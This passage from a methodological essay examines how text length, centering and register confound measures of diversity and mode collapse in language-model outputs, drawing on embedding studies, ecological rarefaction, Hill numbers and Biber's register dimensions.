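The first ten words of a comment contain less content than the first 150, so this test does not quite hold content fixed, although Liu and Shu describe it that way. Bestgen makes the same objection to cutting up texts. The test shows that the score changes even when the authors and topics stay the same, but not whether the cause is the number of words or the additional material in them.

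Their second test used uncut comments. For each political group and month, they replaced every comment with a random comment of similar length from any group and any month. This placebo keeps the lengths and discards everything else about the group. Its monthly scores for conservatives had a correlation of 0.97 with the original scores. The difference between the two groups' changes after December 2022 was 0.0089 in the real sample and averaged 0.0072 across 50 placebo runs, so length alone reproduced 81% of the reported effect.

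Comments of the same length might still differ in content between 2019 and 2024, so in a third test Liu and Shu drew the comments for every month from one pool of 8,000 long comments and cut them to the lengths of that month's real comments. This simulation reproduced 78% of the effect under DeBERTa and 96% under BGE. It reproduced all of the effect under mpnet, though the real difference there was much smaller, at 0.0031.

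The apparent break after ChatGPT came from the way the original study modelled the trend. Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, so their similarity scores fell. Both then held steady. A straight line through the earlier years continued downward, so the steady scores looked like a rise relative to it.

### Comparing texts within length bands

Liu and Shu prefer to correct for length by sorting all comments into five length bands, with boundaries at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words. They calculate the mean pairwise cosine within each band and average the five results with equal weight. With DeBERTa, the difference between the political groups fell from 3.96 standard deviations (p = 0.02) to 1.09 (p = 0.26). With mpnet on the full collection, the difference was 0.00.

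The method requires both groups to have texts in every band, and Liu and Shu set a minimum of five. Language model outputs may not meet this requirement. If a base model's answers all have fewer than 300 words and the assistant's all have more than 600, they share no band, and no reweighting can make them comparable. The top band also has no upper limit, which made sense for Reddit but would group a 100-word answer with a 2,000-word one.

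Liu and Shu found the same problem when they ran these tests on 575,000 answers from eight question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network. This time, average answers on the two largest technical sites grew longer after ChatGPT appeared, from 103 to 109 words and from 95 to 110. DeBERTa similarity rose by about 1.6 standard deviations on both, which could easily be mistaken for homogenization by AI. But the length-only placebo rose more, by 1.90 and 2.09, and almost nothing remained after subtracting it.

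BGE's similarity scores, which were very sensitive to length on Reddit, barely changed with length on the Stack Exchange answers, and mpnet's fell slightly as length increased to about 40 words. A correction factor estimated on one kind of text is therefore unsafe to use on another, even with the same encoder.

Liu and Shu also reviewed 31 studies that use embeddings to measure homogenization and rated how exposed each was to this error. They judged 10 to be at medium risk or higher, including four of the five that used general language models as encoders and five of the nine that followed texts over time with better-suited encoders. Of the 14 studies that used better-suited encoders to compare groups at a single time, they rated none as at risk. Researchers comparing base models with assistants should not rely on that last result, because the two often give answers of different lengths.

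### How centering can reverse a real effect

A common remedy for anisotropy is centering, which means subtracting the average vector from every embedding and then rescaling each result to length 1. Centering each model's outputs on their own average would be useless, because the score is nearly the squared length of that average, and the subtraction sets it to zero before the rescaling. *IsoScore* (2021) similarly notes that zero-centered data will seem to fill the space evenly whatever its real shape. Researchers therefore subtract the average of all groups combined, but this can also go wrong.

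Liu and Shu showed this using a well-known experiment from Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. One group worked alone, a second could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. For comparison, the unaided writers' scores spanned 8.1 points.

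With uncentered embeddings, the effect of one idea persisted under all three of Liu and Shu's encoders. After centering and stretching, it reversed under all three, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations, and the writers with AI help appeared more diverse.

Suppose, for example, that subtracting the overall average leaves remainders of (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) for two AI-assisted stories, and (0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, −0.2) for two unaided ones. The AI-assisted stories are 0.14 apart and the unaided ones 0.40 apart, so the AI-assisted pair is more alike. But stretching the remainders to length 1 discards each story's distance from the average. The cosine is then 0 for the AI-assisted pair and 0.72 for the unaided pair, which makes the unaided pair look more alike.

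In the real data, the AI-assisted stories lay closer to the overall average, partly because two of the three groups had access to AI. The squared distance of each story from its own group's average involves no stretching and doesn't change with centering. This measure recovered the original effect. The AI-assisted stories were also 10% to 17% longer. With length held constant, the effect measured with DeBERTa embeddings was smaller and less certain (0.21 standard deviations, p = 0.06).

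Liu and Shu recommend that any study using embedding similarity report the average cosine of random pairs, handle length explicitly, repeat the analysis with several encoders, and publish the length-only placebo next to the main result. The placebo needs no new embeddings. For model outputs, each replacement would have to come from answers to the same prompt, because otherwise the placebo would mix differences of subject with differences of length.

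### Where length matters little

Some evidence, however, suggests that length alone has little effect on embedding similarity. Foland (2025), in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization*, tested whether the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 stores the length of its input. He had a language model write 490 paragraphs, most of 40 to 100 words, and paraphrase each four times concisely and four times at greater length. He correlated every component of the embeddings with the length of the paraphrase relative to its original. No correlation exceeded 0.45, and Foland concluded that length alone was unlikely to shift the cosine much. Random pairs of texts also had cosines near zero, so this encoder has little of the common component that inflates DeBERTa's scores.

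Paraphrases are a better test than truncation because they change the length while keeping the content. But the result is less clear than the conclusion suggests. The correlations between embedding components and length had a standard deviation of about 0.2, whereas chance would produce about 0.015 across 4,410 unrelated texts and about 0.05 across 490. Many components may therefore depend weakly on length, and weak dependences can add up in a cosine similarity.

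*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct support by comparing human answers with answers from 23 models in 13 languages. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human ones 585. With the encoder BGE-M3, two answers from the same model to the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.870, compared with 0.727 for answers by two different people. Cutting every answer to its first 500 characters reduced this gap only slightly, from 0.143 to 0.134.

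Length therefore explains little of that gap, at least in the openings of the answers. This is compatible with Liu and Shu's results, because the effect they traced to length was less than a tenth as large. An error of 0.01 can produce a spurious trend in a monthly series and still be negligible in a comparison between one model's answers and those of several people. It could change the result of a comparison between two training methods that differ only slightly.

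### Texts of several thousand words

The longest extracts in Liu and Shu's simulation had 200 words, and Doshi and Hauser's stories had eight sentences. These experiments don't show how large the length effect is at 2,000 words, or whether an encoder that is stable at 150 words is still stable at that length. Foland leaves long inputs to future work.

Long texts can also exceed the encoder's input limit, as most of the stories in Ghods and colleagues' comparison did. If the encoder processes only the first 512 tokens, a 2,000-word story and a 4,000-word story that share those tokens get identical embeddings. The score may then seem independent of length only because the encoder never processed the additional text.

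Encoders that accept the whole text tend to give its beginning the most weight. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared embeddings of full texts with embeddings of their parts. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large on one dataset, the full text had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with its beginning, 0.75 with its middle and 0.73 with its end. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) found the same preference for beginnings in eight encoders and suggests that it may come from cutting off long texts during training. Such an encoder would exaggerate the collapse if a model opened every story with the same description of the weather and then told different plots, and would understate it if the model wrote varied openings that all led to the same reconciliation.

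The *emb-diversity* package can get around the input limit by splitting a long text into chunks, embedding each one and pooling the results. The pooled embedding covers the ending of the text, but Gao and colleagues say this kind of averaging pulls the embeddings of varied texts closer together. Cheng and colleagues also warn that mean pooling can dilute the semantic diversity of long outputs.

Another option is to keep the chunks separate and compare passages of equal length. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. They calculated Vendi scores on blocks with equal numbers of tokens from 1,000-round conversations between models, and the scores fell slightly from the early to the late part of the conversations. This method keeps each block within a length that the encoder handles well, but no single 200-word passage can capture a plot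 that unfolds over 2,000 words.

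## Can equal-size sampling be applied to ideas, plots and document structure?

Researchers can also compare plots without embeddings. If a reader or a model can sort a set of stories by plot, researchers can count the plots much as linguists count words, and correct for the size of the set in the same way.

HD-D, the type-token ratio expected in a random sample of fixed size, can count plots, arguments, sentence patterns or the questions a text answers as types, because the calculation needs only a list of items and a rule for deciding which are of the same kind. Ecologists were using the same calculation long before McCarthy and Jarvis named it, because a survey that catches more animals finds more species. In 1971 Hurlbert argued in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* that "species diversity" had become a meaningless term, and proposed replacing it with quantities that have a plain interpretation.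 One was the expected number of species in a random sample of n individuals, which is HD-D multiplied by n. Ecologists call it rarefaction when they use this number to compare collections of unequal size.

### Forty stories against ten

Suppose model A wrote 40 stories for a prompt, model B wrote 10, and a reader sorted both sets by plot.

| Model | Stories | Stories per plot | Plots found | Plots expected in 10 stories |
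|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20, 10, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 6 | 3.8 |
| B | 10 | 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 5 |

A produced more distinct plots than B, but it had four times as many chances to produce a rare one. In a random sample of ten of A's stories, the most common plot is almost certain to appear, and the others appear with probabilities of 0.96, 0.78, 0.59, 0.25 and 0.25. Adding all six probabilities gives an expected count of about 3.8 plots, fewer than B's five.

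With only ten stories, however, B's lead could be luck. About 20% of random ten-story samples from A contain at least five different plots.

Real surveys show the same reversal. *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation* (Chao and Jost, 2012) uses beetle counts from two forest sites. The second-growth forest had 140 species among 976 beetles, and the old-growth forest had 112 species among 237. A random sample of 237 beetles from the second-growth forest would contain only about 70 species.

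### Stories of different lengths

A reader who sorts whole stories gives each story one label, whatever its length. But if a researcher counts plot elements, such as a discovery or a betrayal, a 2,000-word story usually has more of them than a 500-word one.

Ecologists have this problem too. *Species diversity*, an overview of their methods, describes a moth survey in which the same sampling effort caught more than twice as many moths at one site as at another. A story is like a night of trapping, and its plot elements are like the moths caught. *Models and estimators linking individual-based and sample-based rarefaction, extrapolation and comparison* (Colwell, Chao and colleagues, 2012) connects sampling by individuals with sampling by whole sampling units.

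Sampling ten whole stories measures how many different plot elements a reader would meet in them, so longer stories raise the count by containing more elements. Sampling the same number of elements from each pool of stories removes this effect, but a few long stories can then supply most of the sample.

A two-stage draw would control both sizes. The researcher picks the same number of stories from each model, then takes one plot element at random from each story. Any repetition in the sample must then come from different stories. With sᵢⱼ for the share of story j's elements that belong to kind i, the expected number of kinds is

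Σᵢ [1 − Πⱼ (1 − sᵢⱼ)]

where Π multiplies over the chosen stories. The clockmaker and botanist stories each consist of a discovery and a reconciliation. Each kind therefore appears with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the two draws yield 1.5 kinds on average. Two stories with no common element would yield 2.

If longer versions of both stories each add two incidents that the other lacks, the expected number rises to 1.875, although the central plot has not changed. The two-stage draw removes the advantage of having more items, but longer stories still have more room for incidental differences. Extracting only the main events would help if the reader or model can identify them equally well in short and long stories. The two-stage draw is a suggestion, not an established method.

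### Why one sample size is not enough

Bestgen's warning that the chosen sample size can reverse a ranking applies to plots as well. Suppose models C and D wrote 20 stories each. C used one plot 11 times and nine others once each, while D used five plots four times each. These are the expected numbers of plots:

| Sample size | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 1.71 | 3.24 | 5.50 | 10 |
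| Model D | 1.84 | 3.59 | 4.78 | 5 |

C is more collapsed if the concern is how often users get the same story, but D is if the concern is how many different stories the model can tell. According to the documentation of vegan, an R package for ecologists, rankings typically differ between sample sizes and the curves can cross.

Researchers should therefore publish the whole curve, from samples of two up to the size of the smallest set. In the first example, model B stays above model A at every size from 2 to 10, so the choice of size does not affect that comparison.

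### Equal coverage instead of equal counts

Ten stories may include nearly everything that a collapsed model writes but only a fraction of what a varied model writes. Chao and Jost therefore proposed comparing samples at equal coverage. Coverage is the share of the whole population that belongs to kinds already observed. For a language model, it is the probability that the next story will have a plot that has already turned up. With f₁ for the number of kinds observed once and f₂ for the number observed twice, the estimate is

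coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

Neither A nor B has a plot that occurs exactly twice, so the last fraction is 1. Coverage is 1 − 2/40 = 95% for A and 1 − 3/10 = 70% for B. A random sample of four of A's stories would also have about 70% coverage and contain 2.6 plots on average. At equal coverage, B therefore has about twice as many plots as A (5 against 2.6), while at equal size it has only 1.3 times as many. Chao and Jost argue that equal-sized samples systematically distort such ratios. But a coverage estimate from ten stories is very uncertain.

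The word "coverage" has a second meaning in this literature. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, use it for the share of all possible kinds that a sample contains, however rare the missing ones are. They sorted short answers to factual questions by meaning and estimated how many kinds existed in total, including those not yet seen. One of their estimators, with k for the number of kinds observed, is

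estimated kinds = k × n / (n − f₁)

The formula gives 6.3 plots for A and 7.1 for B, but it fails if every story has a different plot, because the denominator is then zero. McCabe and colleagues also found that entropy calculated from a few answers tends to be too low, and that correcting for unseen kinds reduced the error. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) describes estimates of this type as unbiased but extremely variable.

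### Hill numbers

The two versions of the effective number described earlier belong to a family that the ecologist Mark Hill introduced in 1973. With pᵢ for the share of kind i, the Hill number of order q is

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

A higher q gives less weight to rare kinds. At q = 0, the formula counts the kinds, which ecologists call richness. As q approaches 1, it approaches the exponential of Shannon entropy. At q = 2, it is 1/Σ pᵢ². As q grows without limit, it approaches 1 divided by the share of the most common kind, a measure of dominance.

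| Order q | 0 | 1 | 2 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Model B | 5 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

A leads only at order 0, where a plot that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs 20 times. These values are calculated from the observed shares, so they still depend on the number of stories, especially at low orders. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) explains this by linking Hill numbers to the rarefaction curve. Order 2 depends on the start of the curve, while order 0 is the curve's limit at infinite sample size. Sixteen stories contain 120 pairs, enough for a rough estimate at order 2, but they cannot show how many plots a model can write.

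Hill numbers are also easier to interpret than entropies. Suppose a model goes from 100 equally common plots to 10. Every Hill number falls by 90%, but Shannon entropy falls by only half, and the Gini-Simpson index (the chance that two stories have different plots) falls only from 0.99 to 0.90. For this reason, Jost argues in *Entropy and diversity* that entropies are not diversities until they are converted to effective numbers. A separate mathematical book, also called *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), recommends using Hill numbers of all orders together, which gives a second curve to publish next to the rarefaction curve.

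### When kinds overlap

Counting treats any two kinds as completely different. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, object that this makes six species of barnacle as diverse as six dramatically different species. Similarly, a story in which a letter reconciles two brothers and one in which a diary reconciles two sisters count as either one plot or two, depending on the grouping rule.

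Their remedy is to give each pair of kinds a similarity Zᵢⱼ between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). The average similarity of kind i to a randomly chosen member of the collection is

(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

and the diversity of order q is

D_q = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q))

If different kinds have nothing in common, this reduces to the Hill number. For two equally common plots with a similarity of 0.8, (Zp)ᵢ is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 for each, and the diversity is 1/0.9, or about 1.1 plots, compared with a Hill number of 2.

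The method also works without any grouping. Leinster and Cobbold suggest it for microbes, where biologists can measure similarity but cannot agree on what a species is. A researcher could treat every story as its own kind. At order 2, the diversity is then 1 divided by the average similarity over all pairs, including each story paired with itself. For 16 stories with a mean cosine of 0.5 between different stories, the diversity is 1.9.

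However, using cosines as the similarities brings back the problems of embeddings, as it does with the Vendi score. At order 2, a very large collection scores about 1 divided by its average cosine. For Liu and Shu's online comments, this score is about 1.1 with DeBERTa and 9 with mpnet. The formula requires a scale on which 0 means that two texts have nothing in common, and raw cosines do not provide one.

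### Questions that a text answers

To count anything other than words, researchers first need a way to extract it. One option comes from a linguistic theory that describes a text as a series of answers to implicit questions, called questions under discussion. Namuduri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *QUDsim*, use these questions to compare the structure of documents with different content:

1. GPT-4o divides each document into segments, each on a single topic.
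2. It removes names, places and other details, then writes one or two abstract questions that each segment answers.
3. For each question, it looks for sentences in the other document that answer it.
4. Two segments match if each answers enough of the other's questions.

In one example, a head of NASA has to explain to the incoming president why it is a secret that the Earth is flat. In another, the secret is that the Earth is the centre of the solar system. Both stories explain why the public was deceived and then warn of the consequences of telling the truth.

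Six linguistics students searched for the answers by hand, which produced labels for 3,584 pairs of segments. QUDsim reached an F1 score of 0.38 against these labels, compared with 0.29 for embeddings and 0.36 for GPT-4o-mini when asked directly to rate structural similarity. None of these scores is high, but the task is hard for people too, as the sentences that two students chose for the same question overlapped by only 45% on average.

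Document length may affect how finely GPT-4o divides a text into questions. The model-written documents averaged 455 words and 9.8 questions, or one question per 47 words. The human-written ones averaged 1,216 words and 15.6 questions, or one per 78 words. People may develop each point at greater length, or GPT-4o may divide long documents more coarsely. To find out, researchers could extract questions from whole documents and again from each half separately. If the halves together yield many more distinct questions than the whole, the extraction depends on document length.

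QUDsim compares two documents at a time. To apply rarefaction, a researcher would also have to group equivalent questions across all the documents.

### Sentence templates

Part-of-speech templates are easier to extract. A program labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, then looks for recurring sequences of labels. "An ageing clockmaker unearths a sealed letter" and "A widowed botanist discovers an unsent note" share the sequence determiner, adjective, noun, verb, determiner, adjective, noun. Chantal Shaib and colleagues used this method in 2024 to study how common these templates are in model-written text.

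The package that accompanies *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* counts a sequence as a pattern only if it appears in more than two texts, and by default returns the 100 most frequent patterns. A sequence is more likely to pass that threshold when the texts are longer or the collection is larger. Drawing the same number of label sequences from each model, as Guo and colleagues did with words, would remove this effect.

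The same package calculates a compression ratio for the labels, which seems less sensitive to length than the ratio for words. The label ratio was 5.54 for full news articles and 5.50 for their first three sentences, a difference of 1%, compared with 10% for the word ratio. The label ratio also showed more differences between human and model summaries than any other score in the comparison.

### Plot elements

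*Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) looks for plot elements that recur when a model continues the same story many times. GPT-4 was given the first part of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. The policeman tells him to take the second left in 50 of GPT-4's 100 continuations, and the second right in 18. Sixteen continuations mention a bakery.

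These counts also depend heavily on the grouping rule. The second left and the second right count as two kinds if the rule distinguishes directions, but as one if the kind is "the policeman helps". Xu and colleagues note that changing the judging model's instructions changes the level of detail.

The main measure scores 50-word segments of Reddit stories. At each point in a story, the model writes 20 alternative continuations, and GPT-4 judges whether each one contains a plot element similar to a given later segment. The segment scores higher when fewer continuations contain such an element. GPT-4's judgements had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of four people, compared with 0.50 for embeddings and 0.23 for n-gram diversity. The test used only 20 pairs of segments, so the 0.85 is imprecise.

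Equal-size segments control for segment length, but a longer continuation is still more likely to include any given event. The number of continuations also matters, because an element that occurs in 2% of continuations has a 67% chance of being absent from 20 of them but only a 13% chance of being absent from 100. Xu and colleagues saw this effect in a story they built by repeatedly choosing the highest-scoring of 100 candidate segments. The story matched human scores when they scored it using 20 continuations, but with 100 continuations it scored 6.4 points below the human story for the same prompt.

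The method is expensive for long texts because the number of language model calls grows roughly with the square of the length. A 500-word story needs 910 calls, which cost about $7 at the prices used, and a 2,000-word story would need 15,640.

### A test on 70 million claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) have already applied coverage-based rarefaction to meaning on a large scale in *What and Whose Knowledge?*. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded prompts for each. A language model then processed the 1.7 million responses three sentences at a time, breaking them into 70 million factual claims.

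A second model grouped the claims by two-way entailment, putting two claims together if each implied the other. Wright and colleagues used embeddings only to find likely matches. Embeddings alone could not have grouped the claims, because "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" had a cosine similarity of 0.94. For each topic, they reduced the models' claims to the lowest coverage any model had reached, then calculated the Hill number of order 1.

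GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 web pages from a Google search. Most model families became more diverse over time. Giving models search results increased their diversity, and smaller models were more diverse than larger ones. When Wright and colleagues calculated the mean pairwise cosine of the same responses, the differences by model size and access to search results disappeared.

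The claim-based measure is therefore more sensitive, but some of the differences it detects may only be in level of detail. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" implies that it fell in 1989, but not the reverse, so the measure counts the two claims as different kinds. A model that adds dates and figures from search results could score as more diverse without covering more subjects. The study also did not compare the same content at different lengths, so it shows that the method is practical but not how well it controls for length.

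Extracting claims from three-sentence pieces should keep the extraction from getting worse in long responses. This method suits facts better than plots, since a plot event such as a betrayal may take three pages. The extraction still missed about one claim in every four pieces. Wright and colleagues accepted this because they were going to discard many claims at random anyway, but that reasoning holds only if the omissions are random too. If the extractor misses more claims in dense prose, later sampling can't restore them.

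Grouping errors are a greater danger for rarefaction because they create false singletons, kinds that seem to occur only once. According to an automatic check, 13.8% of claims were wrongly left out of a group. In the earlier example, suppose that one of model B's three unique stories is really another version of its most common plot. B then has four plots instead of five, only slightly more than A's 3.8, and its estimated coverage rises from 70% to 80%.

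Biologists have the same problem when sequencing errors make one microbe look like two. Chiu and Chao, in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, replace the observed number of singletons with an estimate. A similar correction might work for claims, but sequencing errors differ from mistakes in judging paraphrases, so researchers would need to test it on claims that people have grouped by hand.

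### Order and moving windows

Rarefaction ignores order, which matters more for plots than for vocabulary. For example, a story changes if the betrayal comes after the reconciliation instead of before it. One remedy is to count ordered pairs of plot elements, similar to 2-grams of words. There are far more possible pairs than single elements, so this needs larger samples.

Namuduri and colleagues account for order by counting runs of consecutive matching segments. Two documents by different models shared an average of 0.8 to 1.2 runs of two segments, while a model's document and a human's shared 0.3 to 0.9. The human documents were longer and so had more chances to match, which means their length is unlikely to explain the lower figures.

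MATTR, the average type-token ratio in a moving window, could also have a counterpart for meaning. The researcher would move the window through a list of the text's claims and count the distinct claims in each window. With 20 claims per window, a plot of these counts could show where a long answer starts to repeat itself. A window measured in words would work less well, because 50 words may contain only two or three claims. Like MATTR, the average count would miss repetitions more than a window apart.

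Windows could also help locate mode collapse across outputs. A researcher could compare the openings of 16 stories with each other, then the middles, then the endings, to see where the stories are most alike. Both uses of windows are proposals, and the right window size for each is an open question.

Some studies already compare meaning across stretches of text or time. Kong and colleagues compared the meaning of blocks with equal numbers of tokens from long conversations between models. Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, repeatedly sampled posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and calculated the mean pairwise cosine similarity of each sample. She kept only the title and first 300 characters of each post, which limits the effect of length but discards the rest of long posts.

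Kopteva also calculated word entropy on equal numbers of tokens, so she applied rarefaction to the words but not to the embeddings. Those tokens came only from the 200 most common words in each sample, so the entropy measures how evenly agents used common words and would not detect a loss of rare ones.

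## How can differences of register be separated from differences of diversity?

Equal-sized samples correct for length but not for register. Linguists have a standard method for measuring differences of register.

### Biber's multidimensional analysis

In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber counted 67 features, such as contractions, nouns and past-tense verbs, in texts from 23 registers. Some features are correlated. For example, texts with many contractions tend to have many second-person pronouns and few nouns. Biber used factor analysis, a statistical method that accounts for such correlations with a few underlying factors. Each feature has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly, and in which direction, the two are related. Biber interpreted each factor by what its features do in communication, and called the interpreted factors dimensions.

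A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its feature frequencies. On Dimension 1, contractions load at 0.90 and nouns at −0.80. A high score indicates involved language, such as conversation, and a low score indicates informational language, such as academic prose. Dimension 2 separates narrative from other writing, mainly by past-tense verbs (0.90) and third-person pronouns (0.73). The other four dimensions concern explicit reference, persuasion, abstractness and how far speakers elaborate as they go.

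The type-token ratio is one of the 67 features and has a loading of −0.54 on Dimension 1, so involved texts tend to repeat more of their words. Length does not explain this, because Biber calculated the ratio on the first 400 words of each text, according to *Appendix C — Linguistic Features*, the documentation of a program that counts such features.

### Word variety at equal length

MATTR also differs between registers. Lijffijt and Nevalainen, in *A simple model for recognizing core genres in the BNC*, calculated it with a 250-word window for 1,424 British texts. Conversation was the most repetitive, fiction less so, and newspapers had more varied vocabulary than academic prose. A simple set of rules using only MATTR and average word length identified which of the four genres a text belonged to for 91.6% of the texts. Always guessing academic prose, the largest group, would be right for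 35%. A law text on alcohol licensing scored 0.472, perhaps because legal drafting requires the same term each time, while the researchers' own article scored 0.597.

Different people wrote those texts, so some of the gap could come from the writers. Johansson (2008), in *Lexical diversity and lexical density in speech and writing*, removed that possibility by having the same Swedish speakers talk and write about the same topics. These are the average vocd-D scores of the youngest and oldest groups:

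| | Spoken narrative | Written narrative | Spoken discussion | Written discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year-olds | 38 | 62 | 47 | 68 |
| University students | 61 | 107 | 81 | 99 |

University students' vocd-D scores for narratives were 75% higher in writing than in speech. Ten-year-olds' written narratives scored about the same as the students' spoken ones, so a comparison that ignored register would show no difference between the two groups. The texts ranged from 50 to 650 words and length affects vocd-D somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain so large a gap between writing and speech.

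Such comparisons are less reliable when researchers join short texts together, as with the pooled news summaries. *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion* (2025) reports a MATTR of 0.88 for Twitter, the highest of its sources, and an MTLD of 252, but both figures come from a single stream of tweets that averaged 21 tokens each. The same calculation gave books a MATTR of 0.09 because the book data consisted of five-word sequences.

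Gracheva (2023) found that register was a major contributor to variation across texts, while writers' social and individual characteristics did not help to explain it. Models are comparable to writers here, so a difference between two models' outputs may really be a difference in register. Pooling the registers does not solve this problem. Biber (2012) argues that average patterns in a general collection of texts do not accurately describe any register.

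Register can also affect embedding scores if texts in the same form have more similar embeddings. Suppose pairs of outputs have an average cosine similarity of 0.7 when they share a form and 0.5 when they do not. A model that writes 16 narratives then has a diversity score (one minus the average cosine) of 0.30. A model that writes eight narratives and eight lists scores 0.41, even if its outputs contain no more ideas, because 64 of its 120 pairs match a narrative with a list.

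### Sixteen models continuing human texts

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used Biber's dimensions to test how well 16 models keep to a register. They gave each model the first 500 words of many kinds of English and Czech texts and compared its continuations with the rest of the human texts. Base models continued the text from the excerpt alone, but instruction-tuned models tended to summarise it or answer questions in it, so they also received an instruction to continue in the same manner and style.

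Human texts drift as well. In English, the second parts scored 1.5 points lower on Dimension 1 than the first parts, meaning that they were more informational. Milička and colleagues therefore divided each model's average shift by a measure of this natural variation:

score = average shift of the model / standard error of the shift between the two human parts

A score further from zero means a larger departure from the human continuation. Most models shifted English texts towards informational language and explicit reference, but hardly shifted them on the narrative dimension. The base version of Llama 3.1 was the closest match overall, with an average shift comparable to the difference between the two human parts. The old base model davinci-002 also matched the human continuations well, particularly on explicit reference, where most other models did not.

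Czech continuations departed much further than English ones. The best model in Czech, Claude 3 Opus, scored nearly 40 overall, which even the worst models in English barely exceeded. But a standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so scores for the two languages are comparable only if the collections are of similar size. None of the base models worked properly in Czech, so base and instruction-tuned models can be compared only in English.

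A shift in the average is different from a loss of diversity. A model could make every text slightly more informational while preserving the differences between them, or pull very involved and very informational texts towards the middle without changing the average. The scores of individual texts are therefore more informative than the average. The instruction-tuned Llama failed completely on some texts, and its continuations of them clustered at about −30 on Dimension 1 and 7.5 on the persuasion dimension. When Milička and colleagues compared two modes of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one that completes text and one tuned for chat, the shifts on the first two dimensions came mainly from fiction, while press and academic texts stayed relatively stable, a difference that an average over all registers would have hidden.

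The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request, also changed the register. With ChatGPT's original long prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's writing was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own writing with a short prompt. Temperature had no systematic effect. Researchers studying mode collapse should therefore keep the system prompt constant, and they cannot rely on a higher temperature to restore a lost register.

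### Measuring the distance from human registers

A 500-word opening shows the model which register to use. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by describing only the situation, such as the speakers and topics of a conversation. They tested seven instruction-tuned open models on five registers: spoken conversation, introductions to research papers, wikiHow instructions, Reddit stories and BBC news. They cut both human and model texts to between 400 and 440 tokens and used samples of 600 texts.

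Biber's 67 features turn each text into a list of 67 numbers, which Nieth and colleagues rescaled so that each feature had the same spread in human texts. They then compared the two collections using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity between two texts x and y,

k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / (2σ²))

which is 1 for identical feature lists and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ comes from the median distance between human texts in that register. The squared discrepancy is

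MMD² = average k(human, human) + average k(model, model) − 2 × average k(human, model)

If the two collections have the same distribution of features, the three terms cancel, apart from sampling error. Two samples of human texts rarely differed by more than about 0.0025. Every model exceeded that value in every register, by far more for conversation than for wikiHow.

The ranking of models depended on the register. The Qwen models were closest to human writing in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B was closest in research papers and instructions. Changing the wording of the conversation prompt hardly affected the ranking, and adding up to three human examples usually helped only a little. Nieth and colleagues also trained a classifier on the same features to tell human from model texts. It was 88% accurate when trained on all registers together and 92% to 99% accurate when trained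 on one register at a time, so the signs of machine writing differ somewhat between registers.

MMD responds to both a shifted average and a narrower range, so it cannot identify mode collapse by itself. For example, suppose a single feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in human texts, and the kernel bandwidth σ is also 1. A model with the human average but half the human spread gets an MMD² of 0.061. A model with the full human spread but an average that is off by 0.57 gets the same score.

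Nieth and colleagues also measured spread directly, by adding up the variances of the 67 features. The total for human texts is about 67, because each rescaled feature has a variance of 1. Models generally fell below the human range in four of the five registers, although Apertus 70B and Llama 3.1 8B were within it for research papers. In conversation, the models varied more than people did. Their dialogues were also less involved than real ones, so some of the extra variance may come from dialogues that read like written prose rather than from richer conversation. These figures describe the grammar and vocabulary of the texts' openings, not their plots or ideas.

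### Splitting diversity within and between registers

Once each output has labels for its register and main idea, computing the effective number of ideas within each register can separate differences of register from differences of diversity. Suppose model A writes half its answers as lists and half as narratives, with two equally common ideas in each form and no idea appearing in both. Model B writes only narratives, with four equally common ideas. Both models have a pooled effective number of 4, but a user who wants a narrative gets two ideas from A and four from B.

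Write w for the share of outputs in a register and H for the Shannon entropy of the ideas within it. The diversity within registers is

within = exp(Σ w H)

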